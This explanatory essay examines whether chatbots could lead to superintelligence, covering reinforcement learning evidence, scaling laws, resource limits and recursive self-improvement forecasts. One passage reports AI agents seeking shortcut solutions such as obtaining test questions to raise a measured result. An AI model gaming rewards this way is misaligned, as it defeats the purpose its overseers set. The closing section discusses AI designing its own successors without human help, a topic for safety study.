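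He rejected the combined approach mainly on historical grounds. In "The Bitter Lesson", an influential 2019 essay, he had argued that methods relying on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to cause problems, but in practice it always has, perhaps because researchers become attached to that knowledge.

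Go fits this pattern, since the program improved when DeepMind stopped training it on human games. But Go has exact rules and can be simulated perfectly. Silver and Sutton say that agents like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones, which is why the field turned to human data. So far, every system with broad abilities has started from human text. Sutton may be right that a better method will replace LLMs, but that wouldn't make them a dead end in the meantime.

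The paper Sutton had written with Silver five months earlier was also more favorable to LLMs, suggesting that learning from experience may already have begun with them. As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes, the paper cites DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's method. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated another hundred million by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first AI to reach medal standard at the Olympiad. Silver and Sutton expect later agents to learn over years from what happens in the world, and they think today's technology is already a good enough foundation.

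### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A model that learns only from its own successes may simply learn to repeat them more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

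The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems that it had not seen in training.

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
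|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Average accuracy can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks. A model might solve problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, the average for one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve B, however many attempts it makes. On a 30-problem mathematics competition from 2024, the base model solved 23 problems given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23.

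Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school arithmetic problems. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, makes a model more reliable within limits set by pre-training. Karan and Du (2025) support this conclusion in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They chose more carefully among a base model's own possible answers and matched the results of reinforcement learning without further training.

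Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had trained several of the models that Yue's group tested, and in *SimpleRL-Zoo* they called the improvement "not merely reranking, but rather a genuine enhancement". The wider literature was also split. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counted about two-thirds of the studies it cited as mainly stressing better results on one attempt, and about a third as reporting that models could solve more problems when given several attempts.

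Some of the clearest evidence for new ability comes from agents. After three rounds of training, the agent in *KARL* (2026) did as well in one attempt as its base model did with the best of eight, and its best of two attempts beat the base model's best of 16. If training only sharpened old abilities, results over many attempts should stay roughly the same. But *KARL*'s comparison stops at 16 attempts, and in Yue's experiments the base models often needed more than that to catch up.

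*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a different training method with a large but fixed number of attempts. The resulting model solved every problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained model solved, plus three that neither did. Both other models gave its solutions a low probability. Yue and colleagues had found that a base model gave its trained successor's solutions a high probability, but they had checked only two problems. A gain of three problems is also small, but it suggests that the narrowing comes partly from the training method.

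In June 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Cai, Fang and colleagues, reported a much larger gain. The researchers first used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they then gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit and continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result for ordinary reinforcement learning confirms Yue's finding. The larger gain is compatible with it, because Yue's group had also found that a model can acquire new reasoning from a stronger teacher. The method therefore differs from that of AlphaGo Zero, which had no teacher.

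Later studies mostly found sharpening, meaning that training made models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Much longer training did bring a modest real gain in reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose by 2.1 percentage points on one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% within 64 attempts.

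Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion parameters through 13 stages of training. Its score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They take the high score with 256 attempts as proof that the model already had the knowledge, although that score also rose, by three of the 128 problems tested. They also planted arithmetic errors in worked solutions and found that signs of these errors in the model's internal activity were as easy to detect at the start of training as at the end. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, identified 13 internal features tied to reasoning that emerged only during training.

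Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. An LLM gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model could produce the solution to any problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making simple skills reliable enough to combine. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed about 36% of the time. The model can then prove something it couldn't in practice prove before, even though none of the steps is new. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says it is still unclear whether a model can learn wholly new skills this way.

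On balance, ordinary reinforcement learning seems mainly to make small models more reliable at what they can already do, though it adds some new ability when the training is long or the problems are just within reach. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Outsiders can't run the same test on the leading models because their makers don't release the base models. The limit Yue's group found is also the base model's ability, which isn't the same as that of the people whose writing it learned from. If a base model would make a discovery once in 10,000 attempts, and a program could recognise it, then training that only made the model more reliable would be enough for it to surpass those people.

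### The mathematics of 2026

Systems trained on human writing should surpass humans first in mathematics, because a program can check the work. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, launched a set of research-level problems called FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and had then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but corrections can't account for a rise of that size.

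However, the people who set these problems already knew the answers. A perfect score shows that Astra can do what specialists in many areas can do, which no single mathematician could match, but it doesn't add to human knowledge.

Open problems are a better test of the imitation objection, since no training text contains their solutions. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

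The manuscripts are still claims, and some are much better supported than others. A Lean proof is nearly conclusive about the statement it proves, but mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper, that it is new and that it matters. Manuscripts without such a proof need ordinary refereeing, which can take months for a single difficult paper. To judge how reliable the model is, mathematicians would also need to know how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

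Yet a few sound and original proofs would be enough to show that a system first trained on human writing can find things that no human had written. They would refute the objection as a general rule. They wouldn't refute Sutton, who had already distinguished mathematics from learning about the physical world. They also wouldn't show whether reinforcement learning created the ability or brought out one the system already had.

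### Where no program can check the answer

Most of what a superintelligence would need to do is unlike proving theorems. Training on checkable tasks could still help with the rest if the model picks up general habits, such as testing its own work, going back after a mistake or breaking a problem into parts. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* cites experiments in which models developed such habits during reinforcement learning, and the habits helped them improve.

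There is good evidence that gains from training carry over to similar tasks. In Yue's experiments, training on one collection of mathematics problems raised a model's score on another from 34.5% to 76.3%. Some of that gain may come from better presentation of answers, which *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found to be the main effect of short training. The evidence is weaker for less similar tasks, as the poor judgment of otherwise strong models in METR's November tests suggests. Sutton told Patel that nothing in current training methods makes a network generalise well, and that researchers adjust their systems until it does. Patel replied that coding agents were getting better at software design, where many solutions work and programmers prefer some to others.

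Silver and Sutton want AI to learn a wider range of tasks by measuring consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, but people who eat the cake can say whether they liked it. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Raters' opinions would then no longer cap the AI's performance, because a strange-looking plan would score highly if it worked.

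But consequences can take years to appear, as in Patel's example of a start-up that pays off only after ten years. Sutton answered that a system can learn to predict its long-term success and treat a rise in that prediction as an immediate reward. In chess, capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and this reinforces the move long before the game ends. The method works well in chess because the program can play millions of games to the end and correct its predictions, but nobody can found a million companies to learn which early signs predict success. Rewarding a measured result can also encourage the wrong behavior. A tutor could raise exam results by teaching Spanish or by getting hold of the questions, and OpenAI's agents showed in July how readily a capable system may look for the second kind of solution.

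Where there is no outcome to measure, training has to rely on human judgement. A system trained this way still has some room to surpass humans, since people can often recognise a better argument or novel than they could write. It has much less room on questions of law, ethics or political strategy on which experts disagree.

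## Would more computing power and data be enough?

Before companies turned to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, they improved their models mostly by adding parameters, training text and computing power, while keeping the same kind of network and the same task, predicting text. If this were enough to reach superintelligence, getting there from chatbots would take a great deal of money but no new ideas. The argument that it would be enough rests on a regularity that researchers call a scaling law.

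### What the formula predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted the results with one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average penalty per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the penalty that even an ideal predictor would incur, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

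If a company uses ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the two reducible terms each shrink to about half their size, since 10^−0.34 is about 0.46 and 10^−0.28 is about 0.52. Training takes about 6ND operations, so this requires a hundred times as much computation. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results. The table's last column gives e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that actually come next.

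| Computation | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible error | Total error (L) | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.12 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 10,000× | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.06 | 1.75 | 17.3% |
| Ideal predictor | – | – | 0 | 1.69 | 18.5% |

These coefficients turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which means that multiplying each input by ten reduces the two terms to 0.45 and 0.43 of their previous values. The original coefficients were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, and because the paper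 rounded its results. The values also vary with the data used. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found about 0.35 for both exponents on a different collection of web text.

Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice has held up better. They recommended increasing parameters and training text in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio barely changes even though the model sizes in the original paper may be wrong by up to 15%.

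The uncertainty about E, the irreducible error, matters most for a forecast. In the newer fit, E is 1.82, which leaves Chinchilla with only about 0.16 of reducible error, not 0.25. So although the shape of the curve is well established, it is unclear how much further scaling can reduce the error.

The formula also predicts only a model's average error, not which abilities it will have. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a proof works, and a model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 90%. The average penalty falls by only 0.0045, less than a twentieth of the fall from the first hundredfold increase in the table, yet the model can now finish proofs it used to get wrong. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could produce an equal fall. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists several phenomena that test the idea that models improve smoothly,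 including emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones seem to lack, and inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at a task. So a company can predict the error of its next model fairly well and still be surprised by what the model can do.

### Diminishing returns

The formula itself predicts diminishing returns, since each hundredfold increase in computation brings about half as much improvement as the one before. Gwern therefore argues in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that the phrase should mean results worse than the known curves predict. Critics usually use it more broadly, to mean either that the improvements no longer justify their cost or that some abilities won't appear in models of any size.

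Marcus has made both complaints for years. The Obsolete Newsletter dates his phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" to March 2022, and his claim that LLMs had reached diminishing returns to April 2024. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus defines the scaling he objects to as adding data and computing power without fundamentally changing the architecture. He had predicted that this would not cure hallucinations (false statements that models make with confidence) and that it would not give models a grasp of abstractions. Marcus (2025) adds in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, so they are not guaranteed to continue.

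GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best example for this argument. It was much larger and more expensive than GPT-4, and OpenAI wrote that it was "not a frontier model". Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, judged it only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark. Carlini, a computer security researcher, was not hostile to the technology, since he joined Anthropic a week later. His verdict shows diminishing returns in the everyday sense but not in Gwern's. In the table, a hundredfold increase moves the typical probability by only two points, so a model could match the curve exactly and still disappoint.

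GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Marcus told Fortune (2025) that it wasn't a terrible model but was "not the quantum leap that a lot of people were led to expect". Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology, thought it only marginally better than its predecessors at some uses and worse at others. The title of his essay was a question, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*

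Newport's larger complaint is that nobody has described a path to superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why the speaker thinks anyone is about to clone one. He says Yudkowsky did the equivalent in an interview by explaining why superintelligence would be bad but not how anyone would build it. After the Hugging Face attack, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that "many, many key technical innovations" were still missing and that scaling LLMs "won't be nearly enough".

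He is right that a scaling law is not a path in this sense. It shows how to lower prediction error, but the claim that low enough error amounts to superintelligence needs a separate argument. Still, engineers have often improved things without a theory of where the improvement would end. The lack of a blueprint is therefore a stronger reason to doubt confident predictions of when superintelligence will arrive than to expect progress to stop.

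Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that progress became harder once companies had used nearly all the open information on the web. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers now find or generate relevant data, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in. People have read and practised far less, yet they apply what they learn to a wider range of tasks.

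If Ng is right, a company's spending buys a long series of particular abilities, each with its own labour cost, rather than general ability at a predictable rate. In that case, a superintelligence would need abilities for which nobody knows how to write the exercises. Ng calls the idea that LLMs will lead to AGI within a few years inaccurate hype, but he expects piecemeal work and the models' limited ability to generalise to keep progress rapid.

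### The price of longer thinking

Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' failures, has questioned the newer kinds of scaling, in which companies use more computation for reinforcement learning or let a finished model write more reasoning before it answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared the two using OpenAI's published charts for o1. Each tenfold increase in computation raised scores about half as much when it was used for reinforcement learning as when it was used for reasoning. Matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning per answer therefore took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

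Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because it gives so little feedback. In pre-training, the model gets an error signal from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning an attempt at a hard problem may run to thousands of tokens and be marked only once, as right or wrong.

Companies could afford this at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost. Suppose pre-training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. Ord thinks companies have largely used up the cheap increases.

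A company pays for pre-training once, but it pays for reasoning every time somebody asks a question. If a model uses 100 times as many tokens to reason, each question costs about 100 times as much to answer.

The main reply is that prices fall. When OpenAI's o3 solved the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an early version of the ARC test, Carlini noted how expensive its method was. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz reports that a later model scored 98% on the same test at 52 cents a task. Some of that saving may be specific to a test that every company had studied by then, but a cost that looks prohibitive when a system first appears is clearly a poor guide to its cost a year or so later. Ord's argument, however, is about the next several multiplications rather than the last few. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+",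 which it is too early to check.

### What researchers thought in 2025

Many AI researchers shared the critics' doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), and 475 people answered. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

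About 67% of the 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half worked in North America. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% probably describes a self-selected part of the sample. The society's traditions may also have influenced the answers. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

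The wording covers all current approaches, not only LLMs, which makes the result more striking but "unlikely" harder to interpret. A researcher could give that answer whether they expected one more invention to bring AGI within five years or expected AGI in the next century.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives reasons for caution about any such poll. Answers depend substantially on how a question is framed, and AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI. In a 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. A similar survey a year later put the date at 2047. A shift of 13 years in one year shows that researchers do not have a settled view of the timing. The AAAI result is good evidence that most respondents thought something was missing, but it is a poor guide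 to how long finding it would take.

### What happened next

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models that never took the same tests, such as one that scored high on an easy test and one that scored low on a hard test. It works much like Elo. Each model gets an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))), where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

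| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, about 12 from o1 to GPT-5, and about 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. Using more models, Epoch estimates that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later page gives 14 points a year.

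In April 2024, Marcus argued that LLMs had reached diminishing returns. That was wrong as a forecast about the leading systems, as was his claim in 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, that AI had hit a "wall". The suggestion that GPT-5 might be about as good as AI would get was also soon contradicted. The disappointment had some basis, since progress in the months before GPT-5 was slightly below Epoch's trend, but Epoch's index then gained 17 points in 13 months. Newport also wrote in late 2025 that the best coding models struggled to produce programs much beyond simple demonstrations. That was out of date within a year, since agents were by then finishing some week-long tasks.

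The critics' predictions that have not been proved wrong are about whether progress will reach superintelligence. Newport described himself as one of the critics who think progress is "stalling well short of superintelligence". It has not stalled, but it is still well short of superintelligence.

The ECI doesn't measure how far chatbots fall short of superintelligence, because its units are arbitrary and no point on the scale marks even human level. It also inherits the faults of the benchmarks it combines. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay on Marcus's site, argues that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence, because they test specific abilities under controlled conditions. Companies also build training exercises that resemble the tests, as Ng's description suggests. If part of the progress is specific to benchmark-like tasks, one would expect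 the index to rise steeply while agents still had low success rates on realistic jobs in law and finance, as they did. But this objection casts more doubt on the size of the gains than on their existence. Only a very strong form of it would imply that progress had stalled despite the 17-point rise.

### One recipe or several

Those who expect superintelligence soon see this record as the continuation of a long upward trend, while Marcus thinks it vindicates his own view. According to Clawdbytes (2026), an automated summary of his May 2026 post, he credits the gains of Claude Mythos Preview largely to symbolic tools rather than pure scaling, and he points out that its ECI score was on trend.

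"Scaling" can mean making a fixed recipe bigger, with the same architecture and training task, or spending more while also changing the recipe. The scaling formula describes the first. Since 2024, companies have mostly done the second, adding reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, long reasoning before an answer, tools such as code runners, and software that manages an agent's notes.

GPT-4.5 is the closest to a public test of scaling up the old recipe, and its modest gains favour Marcus. Chinchilla changed the recipe while keeping the computing budget fixed. An earlier scaling law had implied that companies should put most of any extra computation into larger networks. DeepMind's Gopher fitted this pattern, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla used the same computing budget to train a network a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text,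 and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates the value of this discovery by comparing how much computation training would need under each law to reach the same error. Switching to the new advice was equivalent to having 1.75 times as much computing power for models as small as GPT-2, and 4 times as much for models the size of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find training methods that raise even the exponents.

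The two activities also depend on each other. The gain from the Chinchilla rule grows with size, and reinforcement learning needs a pre-trained model that already succeeds sometimes. The disappointing results from scale alone do not show that scale stopped mattering after 2024.

Marcus may well be right about the narrow claim that a bigger version of the 2022 recipe would never have got this far, but he was wrong about what followed from it. Companies didn't stay with one recipe, so readers who took "hitting a wall" as a forecast of what companies would achieve were misled. *Position* (2026) makes the narrow claim in a more useful form. It accepts that scaling is effective but argues that the shrinking gains from a single model are becoming a bottleneck. It concludes that developers should build systems of agents rather than give up on AGI.

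So the claim that chatbots are a step towards superintelligence depends on a continuing supply of new ideas rather than on scaling alone. No scaling law describes how quickly those ideas will come, and Carlini raised the possibility that each trick is harder to find than the last. Three or four large changes in about as many years is an encouraging record for the companies, but it is too short to extrapolate with any confidence.

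### Text, power and money

If companies relied on the original recipe, they would run short of text before chips. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure already allows for training on good text several times, as Chinchilla's makers did with Wikipedia, which they used 3.4 times. Villalobos's team expected companies to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

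We have reached the lower end of that range, and companies are using text faster than the formula implies. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises error for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that companies deliberately train small models on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to serve to millions of users.

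Training data could still grow if human text ran out, because reinforcement learning produces its own material and models can paraphrase documents or invent exercises. But where no program can check the result, text from a model may add mistakes as easily as knowledge, so a shortage of human text would do the most harm in areas where today's systems are already weakest.

Electrical power sets a looser limit. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly as Nvidia's H100 does. The site could run about 680,000 such chips and do about 2.3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. Training Hoffmann's model with 10 trillion parameters would take 1.75 × 10^28 operations, or about two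 years using the whole site. Newer chips would shorten that considerably, as could a larger site. A further hundredfold increase would need many such sites working together, or much more efficient chips.

The supply of chips was still growing quickly in 2026. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* reports that $89 billion of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July came from data centres.

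Money may be the first constraint. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the current output of the United States. Meanwhile, the ECI has risen by roughly the same number of points each year. If steady gains continue to require spending to multiply, progress will slow when spending growth slows, unless new ideas make up the difference. Investors will keep funding that growth only if customers pay enough for the systems.

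Carlini compares spending on AI to spending on the American space programme. When NASA began in 1958, it received 0.1% of the federal budget. Its share grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four. Someone extrapolating in the mid-1960s might have expected a base on the Moon, but within about five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. The comparison illustrates how spending can end better than it explains why, because Moon landings earned nothing, while AI companies have rapidly growing revenue.

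### Carlini's two futures

Carlini used the comparison to argue for wide margins of error. He wrote in March 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if after five years they had become cheaper and better only in ordinary ways. He thought the outcome would probably fall between the two.

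Carlini's reason was that nobody can point to a law that would stop LLMs. Physics explains why a taller tower won't reach the Moon, but models have gone on to exceed the limits that critics proposed for LLMs. Carlini had proposed some of these limits himself, and until about 2021 he thought next-token prediction couldn't produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth, but admitted he had "no earthly idea" what.

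Carlini also said that if growth was going to continue, a paper or product should show within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one. Training on a model's own successful attempts is now standard. But this was an easy test, since he thought the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had already done almost exactly what he described in January 2025.

If progress reached a plateau, Carlini expected to see more models like GPT-4.5, further training that failed to improve them much, and perhaps a loss of funding. The first two have not happened to the leading systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But Carlini had predicted that the next funding rounds would reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not the models improved greatly. He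 doubted only that investors would go on to provide hundreds of billions or trillions without clear benefits, which has not yet been tested.

He suggested that sceptics commit in advance to a limit on what LLMs could do. He offered four candidates but considered three already partly wrong: that LLMs couldn't learn from a few examples, do better than their training data, or reason beyond a fixed number of steps. The fourth, that they couldn't produce new knowledge, was the last he could think of, though he found new knowledge hard to define because most new ideas combine old ones. OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that models have produced it in mathematics, if enough of the proofs turn out to be sound and original.

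The evidence since March 2025 has made it much less likely that LLMs had nearly reached their limit when he wrote. It bears less on the rest of his range, because the plateau he described would follow another year or two of growth, which runs to March 2027, and his three to five years for expert-level models end between 2028 and 2030.

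## Could today's systems build their own successors?

AI research is one of the expert tasks that language models might learn to do. If they do, chatbots could lead to superintelligence without becoming superintelligent themselves, because models descended from them would do the research that produces it. On this version of the stepping-stone claim, an LLM only has to be good enough at research to find better methods, perhaps including some that have little to do with LLMs.

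Chatbots have already had a small part in AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff worked like those of any other technology company until 2023. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying the answers into their text editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. This trend could end in an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which Anthropic calls "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic says "We are not there yet" and doesn't consider the outcome inevitable.

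### From Good's argument to *AI 2027*

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

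The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later machine manages half the percentage gain of the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a system gains by using what it has to improve itself.

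*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, turns Good's argument into a sequence that starts from existing products. Coding agents help engineers write programs. The company that makes them then develops an automated coder, which can do all the programming that research requires. The automated coder speeds up work on an automated researcher, which also chooses experiments and interprets results. Automated researchers then design a superintelligence.

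The scenario partly answers Newport's complaint that nobody has described a path to superintelligence, although it leaves the hardest part of the path to machines that don't exist yet. It also allows for bottlenecks, because in March 2027 its leading company runs 200,000 copies of an automated coder, but the company's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI. The number of AI workers is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the "workforces" of the leading laboratories will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as they automate research, but even if that is right, research won't necessarily go a hundred times faster.

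### When does progress speed up?

Economists have a standard way to model research that builds on its own results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Suppose AI does all the research, with a fixed supply of chips. In a simplified version of the model, AI's ability A then grows at the proportional rate

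growth rate = c × A^(k − b)

where c is a constant. The exponent k is the return to research effort supplied by AI. If k is 1, doubling AI's ability doubles the amount of research it does. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of ability makes the next proportional gain twice as hard. When k equals b, the two effects cancel and ability doubles at regular intervals. Growth speeds up only if k exceeds b.

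The table takes k = 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

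With b at 0.8, each doubling takes 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. The intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into 7.7 years. Ability can't become infinite, so k would have to fall or b would have to rise before then. With b at 1.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and ability still grows a thousandfold, but over two decades. A modest difference in b therefore determines whether the doublings speed up into an explosion or slow down, and nobody can measure b precisely.

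Good in effect assumes that k is larger than b. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many people make a similar assumption when they treat full automation of AI research as enough for an intelligence explosion. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI differs because it can supply some of that effort itself, but possibly not enough.

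In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, the researcher Tom Davidson guessed that software progress might become ten times faster once AI could fully automate AI research. He defined software progress as every source of improvement except more computing power, and said it made up about half of recent progress. He also warned that diminishing returns could prevent the acceleration.

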